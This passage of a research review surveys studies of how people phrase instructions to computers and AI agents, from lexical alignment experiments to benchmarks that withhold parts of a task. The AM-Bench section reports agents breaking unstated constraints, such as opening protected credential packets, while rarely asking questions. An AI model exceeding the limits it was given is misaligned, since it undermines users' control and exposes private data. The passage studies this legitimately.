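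*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments in which participants took turns with a partner, choosing the picture that matched the partner's description and then naming a picture themselves. Some believed that the partner was a person and others that it was a computer, but all the partner's responses came from a script. Participants tended to repeat the partner's words in both typed and spoken versions of the task. They did so more when they believed the partner was a computer, and more with computers that the researchers had presented as less capable. Wu and Cai describe a 2006 experiment in which people copied a program's words more if the start-up screen introduced it as basic rather than advanced.

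Speakers also respond to signs of how well a computer understands them. In a 2003 study that the 2010 review describes, people talked to an animated character and matched its speed of speech. They sped up less with a fast-talking character when it seemed to have trouble understanding them. Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues (2021), in *Lexical Alignment to Non-native Speakers*, similarly conclude that speakers adapt their words to non-native partners only when they think it necessary.

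Copying a program's wording made sense when programs recognised few words. A current AI agent understands both "mailing list" and "distribution list", so its user gains little by copying its term.

### Sentence structure and extra detail

Beliefs about the partner seem to matter less for sentence structure. Cowan, Branigan and colleagues (2015), in *Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices*, had people play a picture game with a person, a computer with a humanlike voice or a computer with a robotic voice. After a partner described a cowboy "offering the banana to the robber", participants tended to use the same structure for their next picture, rather than that of "offering the robber the banana". They even copied "a circle that is purple", although people normally say "a purple circle" about 95% of the time. Participants judged the humanlike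 computer to be more advanced and competent than the robotic one, but the amount of copying did not differ reliably between the three partners.

*Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction* (Dunn and Cai, 2025) examines unnecessary detail, such as saying "blue square" when there is only one square. Participants again took turns choosing and naming shapes with a scripted partner, which was presented as either a person or a computer. The partner either always included an unnecessary detail or never did. In the second experiment, the partner described features that never came up in the participants' own pictures, so that participants could not just repeat its adjectives. In the third, the partner spoke in a natural or robotic voice instead of typing.

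| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary detail, after a wordy partner | 56% | 59% | 68% |
| Unnecessary detail, after a concise partner | 16% | 18% | 15% |
| Unnecessary detail, to a "computer" | 39.6% | 39.5% | No reliable difference |
| Unnecessary detail, to a "person" | 30.1% | 37.8% | No reliable difference |
| Rated competence of the "computer" (out of 7) | 6.56 | 6.25 | 6.16 |
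| Rated competence of the "person" (out of 7) | 6.71 | 6.44 | 6.64 |

Participants strongly copied how much detail their partner gave, and they copied "computers" and "people" to the same extent. In the first experiment, they also gave "computers" somewhat more unnecessary detail overall. Dunn and Cai suggest that participants were trying to help a less able listener.

The ratings fit this suggestion badly. People rated the computer as reliably less competent than a person only in the third experiment, and there they gave both partners similar amounts of detail. In the first experiment, they gave the computer more detail but rated it about as competent as a person. That difference in detail also disappeared when Dunn and Cai included the participants they had excluded for not believing what they were told about their partner. This is less surprising, since those participants did not hold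 the belief being tested.

Speakers' opinions of a partner's competence may predict how they give instructions better than the label "computer" does. In the third experiment, people who rated a concise partner as more competent gave it less unnecessary detail, whether they thought it was a person or a machine. But they rated the partner only after the task, so this doesn't show that they formed their opinion before giving the instructions.

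People who doubt a machine's ability may say less to it. Dunn and Cai cite a 2020 study in which speakers used fewer adjectives when describing an object to a computer than to a person, presumably because they thought short phrases would be easier for a computer to follow. Being brief makes sense if a speech recogniser often mishears words, but extra detail is more useful if the program recognises every word and might confuse two objects. A speaker who believes only that computers are generally less able than people can't tell which of these problems to expect.

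People copy a computer's words more than a person's, but they don't copy its sentence structure or level of detail any more than a person's. Branigan and colleagues argue in their 2010 review that speakers' beliefs about their partner should have most influence on choices that affect meaning, because those choices matter more to being understood and are easier to make deliberately. A program might recognise "couch" and not "sofa", but one that can process "offering the banana to the robber" can probably also process "offering the robber the banana", so the speaker gains nothing by copying the structure. Dunn and Cai similarly conclude that people copy structure and level of detail mainly automatically, and copy words partly to suit the partner.

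The argument is weaker for redundancy, because extra detail can help a listener find the right object. Dunn and Cai's task may also have been too easy to reveal an effect of beliefs. Participants rated even the computer above 6 out of 7, and few can therefore have thought it needed help with red hearts and blue squares.

### A machine that hesitates

A machine's voice may give its user a false idea of its abilities. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested whether hesitations have this effect. They analysed data from 56 people in Ireland who played a naming game with a simulated speech agent. The agent spoke fluently to 30 of them and began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for the other 26. Everyone filled in the Partner Modelling Questionnaire before and after the game.

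The groups gave their agents similar ratings for competence and dependability before the game. Afterwards, these ratings fell for the fluent agent but not for the hesitant one. Ratings of human-likeness and flexibility did not change reliably for either agent. The hesitations therefore seem to have prevented a drop in people's opinion of the agent rather than improved it. Participants never learned whether the agent had picked the right objects, so the drop can't have been a response to its mistakes.

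The game also tested whether people took the agent's point of view. Horton and Keysar had run a similar test with human listeners. Each participant saw a grid of objects, some of which the agent could not see, and always had to name a small object, such as a small bone. In some rounds both partners could see a larger bone, in others only the participant could, and in the rest there was no other bone.

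People used words like "small" far more often when there was a larger bone, even if the agent could not see it. They were slightly more likely to use such words when the agent could see the larger bone. Horton and Keysar's hurried speakers had behaved in much the same way.

Jacka and colleagues expected hesitations to make people think more about what the agent could see, but found no clear effect. They suggest that the hesitant agent may have made people more egocentric, but their estimates are very uncertain, and the estimated difference between shared and private objects was the same for both agents. As in the study of sentence structure, changing the machine's voice affected what people thought of it but had no clear effect on what they said to it. However, an unnecessary "small" did no harm, and people heard nothing that might have prompted them to change what they said.

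### Matching baskets with an AI model

Large vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can play the director or the matcher without a script. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's card task for these models. The director described 12 baskets by text chat, and the matcher had to find them among 18 and put them in order. Each pair did this four times, in the same roles and with the same baskets in a new order each time. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off so that it would answer quickly. The human participants knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, but not which.

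| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Correct in round 1 | Average change per round | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4 points | Fewest, and falling by about 75 a round |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | −5 points | About three times as many as human pairs in round 1, with no reliable fall |
| AI | Person | 17 | 85% | −15 points | About twice as many as human pairs in round 1, with no reliable fall |
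| Person | AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | No reliable change | Most, with no reliable fall |

Human pairs improved much as they do with tangrams. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round. Two copies of the model started out more accurate than the human pairs, but their accuracy fell over the four rounds, from 92% to 90%, 84% and 77%. They used around 450 content words a round, or nearly 40 per basket, and their descriptions did not get shorter. The AI matcher often repeated the whole description back and asked for confirmation, whether or not there was any doubt.

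People who directed the AI adapted to it. They used about 100 more descriptive words a round than people directing another person, and shortened their descriptions from round to round almost as quickly. In one exchange, the AI matcher kept asking whether a rabbit basket had little feet, and the director began to mention the feet unprompted. By then the director had stopped mentioning the rabbit's red eyes, but the AI brought them up again.

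Human matchers with an AI director were worse off. When one asked how to tell two similar baskets apart, the director gave sensible answers for two rounds, then described the wrong basket in the third. Some matchers asked questions at first, then seemed to give up. People rated an AI partner's capability at 2.6 to 2.8 out of 5, and a human partner's at 4.7 to 4.8.

In later rounds the AI director sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or mixed them up, so even a perfect listener would have made mistakes. These errors caused much of the fall in accuracy and had little to do with judging what the listener knew. A few trial sessions suggest that turning off the model's reasoning may have contributed. With reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2 got 92% to 100% right in the last round, although Zeng and colleagues ran each setting only once or twice. Pairs that combined GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini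 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2, but there were too few sessions to compare the models properly.

### Conflicting results, and the prompts behind them

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of AI models and got quite different results. They used GPT-5 in October 2025, with a low level of reasoning. Partners took turns describing tangram figures over five blocks of ten. The matcher could not reply, but both partners saw after each choice whether it was right.

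| Pair | Correct, first block | Correct, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% (reached by the fourth) | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | Between the other two | About 30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 learned to communicate almost perfectly, but their descriptions did not get shorter. Most of these descriptions listed shapes and angles, whereas people usually compared the figure to something, such as an ice skater.

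People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. Nobody had told them what their partner was, but 83% of those playing with GPT-5 worked out that it was an AI. They may have written more because they thought an AI needed more detail. They may equally have been responding to its errors, or copying its long messages, as Dunn and Cai's participants copied a wordy partner. A live exchange can't show which explanation is right.

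In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 then wrote messages about as short as those between two people. They were slightly more accurate than before, but still much less accurate than two people. A person and a model may interpret the same figure differently, so a short label that is clear to one may be unclear to the other.

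Members of both teams then collaborated on *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They used the baskets again, with five rounds and only AI pairs, and ran ten sessions for each combination of model and prompt. The models were GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5. They based one prompt on the first basket study, telling the director to be "concise but informative". They based the other on Jones and colleagues' second experiment, telling the director to make descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and to use just one or two words in later rounds.

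| Model | Words per round, general prompt | Words per round, explicit prompt | Correct in round 5, explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,251 | About 465 | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 710 | About 173 | 97.5% |

With the explicit prompt, which told it to be brief, GPT-5.5 shortened its descriptions from about five words per basket in the first round to fewer than three in the last, using labels like "rect picnic". Both models stayed wordy with the general prompt. The prompts also differed in other ways, including the answer format, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference.

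The follow-up attributes the conflict between the earlier studies to their prompts. This explains why only some AI pairs became brief, but not why accuracy had fallen in one study and risen in the other. In the follow-up, accuracy was high with both prompts, even for GPT-5.2 with a prompt much like the original. A likelier cause is a change in what the models could see from earlier rounds. In the first basket study, they kept the text but not the pictures, so they could reread a description without seeing which basket it referred to. The follow-up kept the pictures and marked which choices had been right, but it did not test this change separately, so its effect remains uncertain.

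Two models can settle on a short, stable label without having reached an agreement as people do, because two copies of one model may describe a basket alike anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (June 2026) addresses this problem by comparing real pairs of models with artificial pairs that have no shared history. It concludes that the models succeed at a tangram task without forming conceptual pacts.

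GPT-5.5 was the newest model in the basket studies, and OpenAI has since replaced it. Newer models may keep better track of the baskets, and some may shorten their descriptions without being explicitly told to. The follow-up also had no human players, so it did not test whether people would find GPT-5.5 a better partner than the earlier models.

When the researchers wrote these prompts, they too were instructing a listener whose abilities they had to guess. A person told to be concise but informative would probably say less about a basket once the other player had found it three times. The models did not do this when given the general prompt, but they could once the researchers stated the rule explicitly.

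## Interviews and observation of people instructing AI agents

People who use AI agents at work choose what to delegate, and they bring beliefs they formed while using earlier products. Researchers study these people through interviews, observation and logs of what they typed. These methods cover real products and long tasks, but they can't isolate the effect of a belief the way an experiment with a scripted partner can.

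### One project, two briefs

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution to imagine that someone new was joining their team. Each participant chose a project that would take a few months, such as planning a major home renovation. They then had 20 minutes to write a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes to write one for an AI. The researchers described the AI as competent, powered by the latest models (at the time, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5), and able to run code, search the internet and write documents.

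The briefs averaged 175 words for the colleague and 346 for the AI. Briefs for the colleague explained why the project mattered and often left the method open. Briefs for the AI contained three kinds of extra instruction.

| Addition for the AI | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outputs | All 16 | A score from 0 to 100 for how novel a piece of research is, with reasons |
| Sources to use | 8 | The city's building and planning departments, for the renovation |
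| Rules for checking in | About half | Wait for approval of the search criteria before looking for papers |

In interviews, participants said they made these additions because of what they thought an AI could and couldn't do. They doubted its judgement and expected it to follow instructions literally and miss the point. One feared that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Participants also expected an AI to keep going when it should stop and ask, or to "steamroll right ahead", as one put it. They thought it knew a vast amount but might apply the wrong part of it to their project. They also believed it could read almost anything with almost no effort.

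This last belief makes the word counts harder to interpret. One participant said that she would not give a person 5,000 files at once, because human attention is valuable. Participants may therefore have kept the colleague's brief short partly to save the colleague's time, and a speaker might write more for an AI even if she thought the two equally able. Participants also pictured a colleague who had already been through a hiring process. The man planning the renovation said that he shouldn't have hired anyone who didn't know to go to the planning department.

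The study's main weakness is that nobody carried out the briefs, so it can't show that the AI needed the extra 171 words or that a colleague would have managed without them. Having the same person write both versions may also have encouraged them to make the two different. The participants worked for a large technology company that paid for their computing, which probably helped them think of an AI's time as free.

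In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) point out that findings about users' beliefs are hard to compare because interviews, drawings, prediction tests and other methods rest on different assumptions. Someone who calls an AI a literal executor in an interview might still predict correctly what it would do with a particular request.

### Beginners with an agent

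Petridis and colleagues' participants had used agents extensively. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people in the United States who had never used an agent, though most of them used chatbots often. Each person spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks, thinking aloud while using OpenAI's Operator or a rival agent called Manus. The three possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

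Many participants did not know what the agents could do or how much detail to give. Some thought they had to give the agent a task one step at a time, so they typed only the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task, and these participants felt trapped. Others wrote very detailed prompts to stop the agent from going astray. One participant had expected to supply the source material for a set of slides and was delighted when the agent did the research itself.

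They also misjudged what the agent needed from them. Operator could not make slides itself, so it asked people to take over its browser, sign in to Google Slides and hand back control. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides, and one complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without explanation, and some people blamed their computer's settings or their own mistakes, so they learned nothing from the failure about what the agent couldn't do.

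The agents made wrong assumptions about the users as well. One participant, who knew little about bats, asked for slides about them and got little more than photographs. The participant complained that the agent had assumed expert knowledge. Another was annoyed that an agent planning a holiday never asked whether to book a room with one bed or two.

These people were in their first hour with an unfamiliar product, so much of the confusion might disappear within a week. The study also had no comparison group using a chatbot or a human assistant. Participants generally completed the tasks, and their average usability rating for each combination of task and agent was between 70 and 91 out of 100. But Shome and colleagues say they deliberately chose simple tasks that the agents could do, and that the same problems would probably be worse in harder work. OpenAI has since merged Operator into another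 product, so the sign-in problems may already be out of date. The uncertainty about how much to say is likely to last longer, because a blank text box gives a new user few clues.

### Testing a partner during the work

A user who doesn't know what an agent can do might start with a small test. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) saw chess players do this in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*. Each of 21 chess club members played a game with an AI partner. On every turn, the player either named a type of piece and let the AI choose the move, or let the AI name the type and then chose the move themselves. The AI played at the level of an intermediate club player throughout, but the researchers did not tell the players this.

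Some players used turns with an obvious best move to test the AI. One player let the AI name the piece to play, "to see if it knows to move" a piece under attack. Such a test is informative because the player already knows the right answer. A manager who knows who should receive a report could test an office agent the same way, by asking it to list the recipients before she lets it send anything.

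Players sometimes changed their minds about the AI after a few bad moves. One lost a knight early on and spent the rest of the game limiting what the AI could do. Another thought the AI's moves were getting "worse and worse", although its strength never changed, and became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose. A third said they couldn't tell how good the AI was, but kept relying on it in case it saw further ahead.

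The study is only indirect evidence about instructions, because players could tell the AI only the type of piece to move. They also explained their choices after the game, when they knew the result. An agent's abilities may be harder to test than a chess partner's. For example, an office agent that lists the right recipients may still attach the wrong file. Even in chess, where the researchers had chosen a program that makes mistakes like a person's, one player found its moves "either reasonable or really, really stupid".

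### When the user has not decided what she wants

*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that users both overrate and underrate AI. Because an assistant sounds fluent, people assume it can work out goals they haven't mentioned. But they also give it generic commands when it could help in much more specific ways. Underrating can be risky too. In an example from Sanchez and colleagues, a user wrongly believes a coding agent can't read certain files, so lets it send sensitive data to another company.

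Jo and colleagues' more unusual claim is that users often have not decided what they want. For example, a person who asks for an essay may not yet know what she wants to argue. If the AI writes a polished essay anyway, it chooses the argument for her, and she may accept one that she would have rejected after an hour's thought.

This is a problem for any theory in which the speaker knows what she wants and only has to decide how much of it to say. A manager who forgot to name the recipients can supply the names when asked, but asking a writer which argument she prefers may get nothing useful if she doesn't have one yet. A participant in Petridis and colleagues' study likewise said that people often lack a clear picture of what they want at the start of a project.

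Jo and colleagues consider the objection that users could simply learn to write better prompts. They reply that people who are still exploring a task don't know what help to ask for. Explaining the system may not be enough either. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who had been told how a writing assistant worked found it easier to use but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Jo and colleagues also address the objection that users will find it harder to predict an assistant that sometimes writes the essay and sometimes asks questions first. They would have the assistant show users its estimate of which stage of the task they have reached.

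They find it harder to answer the objection that most people want a quick result and that making them reflect first is paternalistic. They accept that this tension is real and that nobody knows the right balance. A quick draft may also be the easiest way for someone to find out what she wants, since criticising an essay is often easier than describing one that doesn't exist. Petridis and colleagues suggest that agents produce rough drafts for this purpose but haven't tested the idea.

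Jo and colleagues do not measure how often users lack a settled intention. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. A language model sorted the sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type of user kept a stable goal and corrected the details. Users changed their goal partway through in only 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. These figures may understate how often users lack a settled intention, because a user who settled for the agent's first idea would look like someone whose goal never changed. Coders may also have clearer goals than people asking for essays or advice.

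### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Logs also show how people's supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and with other agents that use its models. According to a wiki summary, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

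Users can approve more actions automatically and also interrupt more often. Someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. But the increase in automatic approval may not be entirely due to growing trust. Claude Code required approval by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reprinted in The Greek Courier) notes that some users may have been adjusting the settings to their taste. People who disliked the agent also probably gave up long before their 750th session.

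Approval is a weak sign that a user has judged the agent's ability. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that the company has made automatic approval the default on most plans. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

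In the survey, the freedom developers gave their agents also varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If developers were matching that freedom to what an agent does well, it would probably vary more between kinds of work. Habit and attitude to risk may matter more, although some of the variation could come from developers using different agents.

In Baumann and colleagues' data, agents asked questions in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They pushed back about 15 times for every question an agent asked. Questions could not have prevented all of these objections, because asking a user what she wants won't reveal a bug in the code.

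Anthropic, by contrast, found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the company's summary, reposted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals. That comparison covers only the most complex tasks, while Baumann and colleagues' 3% covers every kind of task and several agents. The developers in their study were also early adopters, who may have worked differently from the average user.

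*How much freedom do we give AI agents*, by the software company Darwin AI, reports that 35% of Claude Code's stops in the Anthropic study were to offer a choice of approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). In those cases the user evidently noticed a gap that the agent had not asked about.

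Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined instructions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A typical prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work and the people. After adjusting for these, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from bottom to top.

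Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a Python script must enforce. But Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people worded their directions, so the study can't show that experts give more precise instructions. It also doesn't show whether people write shorter or longer instructions as they get used to an agent. Petridis and colleagues expect users to relax their instructions as trust grows, but each of their participants wrote only one brief for an AI.

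### Real limits or outdated beliefs

The beliefs that Petridis and colleagues recorded are about models from 2025, and models' abilities can change a lot in a year. The Decoder cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Baumann and colleagues cite 12 hours for later agents. A user who learned to write long briefs for an older model may never find out that shorter ones would work with a newer model, because the long briefs keep working.

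Several findings suggest that people give agents more direction than they need. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more freedom than users allow them, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Claude Code users already leave about 80% of decisions about how to do the work to the agent, while making about 70% of the decisions about what to do. In the experiment on coding specifications described earlier, removing whole sections had no credible effect on how often the agent solved the task.

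Other evidence suggests that the beliefs are partly right. The low rate of questions in Baumann and colleagues' logs fits the fear that an agent will go ahead without asking. In September 2026, the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were still stepping in because agents had misunderstood the task or changed more than the developers had asked for. Success on longer tasks doesn't show that agents can handle incomplete instructions, because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, the usual tests give complete instructions at the start. An agent might do 12 hours of work correctly from full instructions and still guess wrong about who should receive a report when the instructions don't say.

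Step-by-step directions will likely go out of date faster than the rest of a brief, and they can hold a capable agent to a worse method than it would have chosen. Even a very capable agent will need facts about the user's situation, such as the names of the six regional managers. Rules for checking in depend partly on how much damage a mistake could do. Some of Petridis and colleagues' participants also wanted these rules to slow the AI down enough that they could keep up with it, which will be harder with faster models.

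## Tests that withhold information from AI agents

Logs of real work record what users typed but rarely what they meant, which makes it hard to tell how often an agent guessed wrong. A controlled test starts with a complete task that has a known right answer. Researchers remove one piece of the instruction, or make it vaguer, and score the agent's work against the original task. They also run the agent on the complete version. If it succeeds there but fails on the incomplete one, the missing piece probably caused the failure.

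In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) partly automated this method. A language model picked out removable pieces of tasks from three existing tests, and the researchers ran agents several times on each shortened task to see how much the cut mattered. With some cuts the agents failed every time, with others their results varied, and with others they reliably worked out what was missing. The researchers discarded cuts that produced a different but sensible task. For example, cutting the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users, so an agent that lists everyone has done what it was told.

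Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 tasks in one set when given the original versions. On shortened versions, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the tasks, and on 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. Models differed widely in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts at these shortened tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any in a set of programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when the description of the user suggested they were unwelcome. It asked 266 in 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting there waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive.

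### Missing goals, context and rules

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of gap in the instructions for 48 office and computing tasks. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do were either unclear or missing. The researchers ran every version three times with each of the 20 combinations of five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

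Completion and compliance were scored separately. Completion meant producing the intended result by the required steps. Compliance meant following the original rules, including any the agent had not been told.

| Gap in the instruction | Completed | Complied | Both | Agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal unclear | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
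| Context unclear | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints unclear | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Averaged over the unclear and missing versions, gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, and gaps in the context cut it by 51.3. Gaps in the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0. A user who looked only at the finished work would usually not know that the agent had broken a rule.

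In one example task, the agent has to find three meeting times for a customer review across several time zones and draft the invitation. One of its tools fetches a "validation packet" of private material that the agent doesn't need.

| Version | What the request says about private material | How the tool is described |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Do not open protected profiles or validation packets | Exposes protected credentials and is not needed |
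| Constraints unclear | Decide whether a related profile is needed, but avoid clearly secret material | Used to complete the final submission |
| Constraints missing | Use any readiness or validation material that appears useful | Gets the complete validation packet for the task |

If the agent opens the packet, finds three suitable times and writes a good invitation, it passes on completion and fails on compliance in all three versions. Failing it on compliance is fair when the request prohibited opening the packet. But in the version with missing constraints, the request reads almost like a suggestion to open it, and a new colleague would probably do so too. The guidelines for writing these versions allowed similar hints in other tasks, which helps explain why none of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints succeeded. The result for unclear constraints is better evidence of the agents'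 judgement. In this task, they still had a reason to hesitate, because the request included a warning about secret material. Across all 48 tasks, agents broke a rule in more than half of the runs with unclear constraints and asked a question in only 5.8%.

Completion also depends on how an agent does the work. In one run of another task, an agent's report passed every content check, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had skipped a required step and used an alternative tool. Some of the fall in completion may therefore come from agents that did useful work but didn't follow the required method.

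Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, presumably because they had no clear way to continue. An agent that doesn't know about a rule can finish the job without noticing that anything is missing. Similarly, Schober and Conrad's survey respondents had no reason to ask whether a lamp counted as furniture.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average for the same model and harness on the complete task. When constraints were missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and the matching runs on the complete task succeeded about 65% of the time, so the estimated success rate would rise from zero to 3.2%. Compliance would rise from 4.7% to 9.4%, which means agents would still violate a constraint in about nine runs out of ten. When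 goals were missing, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%. Huang and colleagues advise users to state the constraints first, since agents are unlikely to ask about them.

The estimate assumes that the user would supply everything missing, and it ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. But the agents might have asked more if they had expected a reply, and at least one harness ran in a non-interactive mode.

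How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its incomplete runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in the OpenClaw harness. A user who knows how often a model asks questions in one product therefore can't assume it will ask as often in another.

### Well-supported answers to the wrong question

Researchers invented most of these gaps, but Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, began with gaps that real users had left. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked DR Tulu, an agent that searches the literature and writes long reports with citations, questions from their own work. When a report disappointed them, they rewrote the question and tried again until satisfied.

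Wen and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 203 such questions and found that 176 of the last versions contained new information. In 45% of these 176, the user had added the scope of the question, such as a period, a place or a population. In 37% they had added a precise technical term, and in 33% a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare. Some questions gained more than one kind.

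These percentages come from only three people and exclude questions that DR Tulu answered well the first time. The users may also have learned some of the terms from the first report. If so, they worked out what to ask by reading an answer, much as Jo and colleagues would expect, and had not left out something they already had in mind.

Wen and colleagues then had a language model make the same kinds of cuts to questions from three existing tests. To check whether the shortened questions looked natural, they also had the model shorten the researchers' final questions, and asked another model to tell these from the researchers' own first attempts. The second model was right 58% of the time in one trial and 54% in another, little better than guessing. The wording was therefore fairly natural, but this doesn't show that real users leave out as much at once. The table gives the range of results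 across the three tests for questions with all the applicable kinds of information removed.

| Agent | Loss in answer score | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 36–63% | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 26–65% | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 40–60% | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Removing the scope or the technical terms usually did more harm than removing the preferences. When a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery no longer mentioned the surgery, the report dealt mostly with bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some cuts did no harm, and one answer improved from 0.59 to 0.84 after "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", because the agent still covered both substances and added others.

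The citations were about as reliable as before. When the most information was withheld, the share of cited documents that supported their claims went from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4 and from 50% to 51% for DR Tulu, and neither change was statistically significant. Checking the sources of such a report will therefore not show a reader that it answers a different question from the one intended.

In three of the four kinds of cut, scores fell more for reports that stated an assumption than for those that showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the worst gaps. Stating an assumption also lets the user see and correct it, a benefit the scores do not measure. DR Tulu could not hold a multi-turn conversation, so asking a question would have helped it little.

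### Questions about the wrong facts

An agent may ask many questions and still not find out what it needs. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks that tests for this problem. The agent must plan something, such as a delivery route or a nurses' rota, from a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows the current facts and answers the agent's questions.

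Some of these facts change the best plan, while others, called twins, sound just as important but make no difference. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list vehicle 1 as due back by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best routes. The twin is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't change the best plan.

Tang and colleagues use software to calculate how much each fact matters. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if it can't be carried out. For plans in between, the loss is the fraction by which they fall short of the best. The value of a fact is then

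value = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

The value of asking about a fact is the most the agent risks losing if it chooses the safest plan without knowing that fact. If the same plan is best either way, the value is zero. For a sweet maker, a change in the price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so asking about the price gains nothing. A change in the price of maltose alters the best recipe, so that price is worth asking about.

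The researchers told the agents to ask questions before planning, because their first plan would be carried out. The agents' first plans were unworkable on 5% to 28% of tasks, depending on the model, when they had all the facts from the start, and on 58% to 98% when they had to ask for the facts.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
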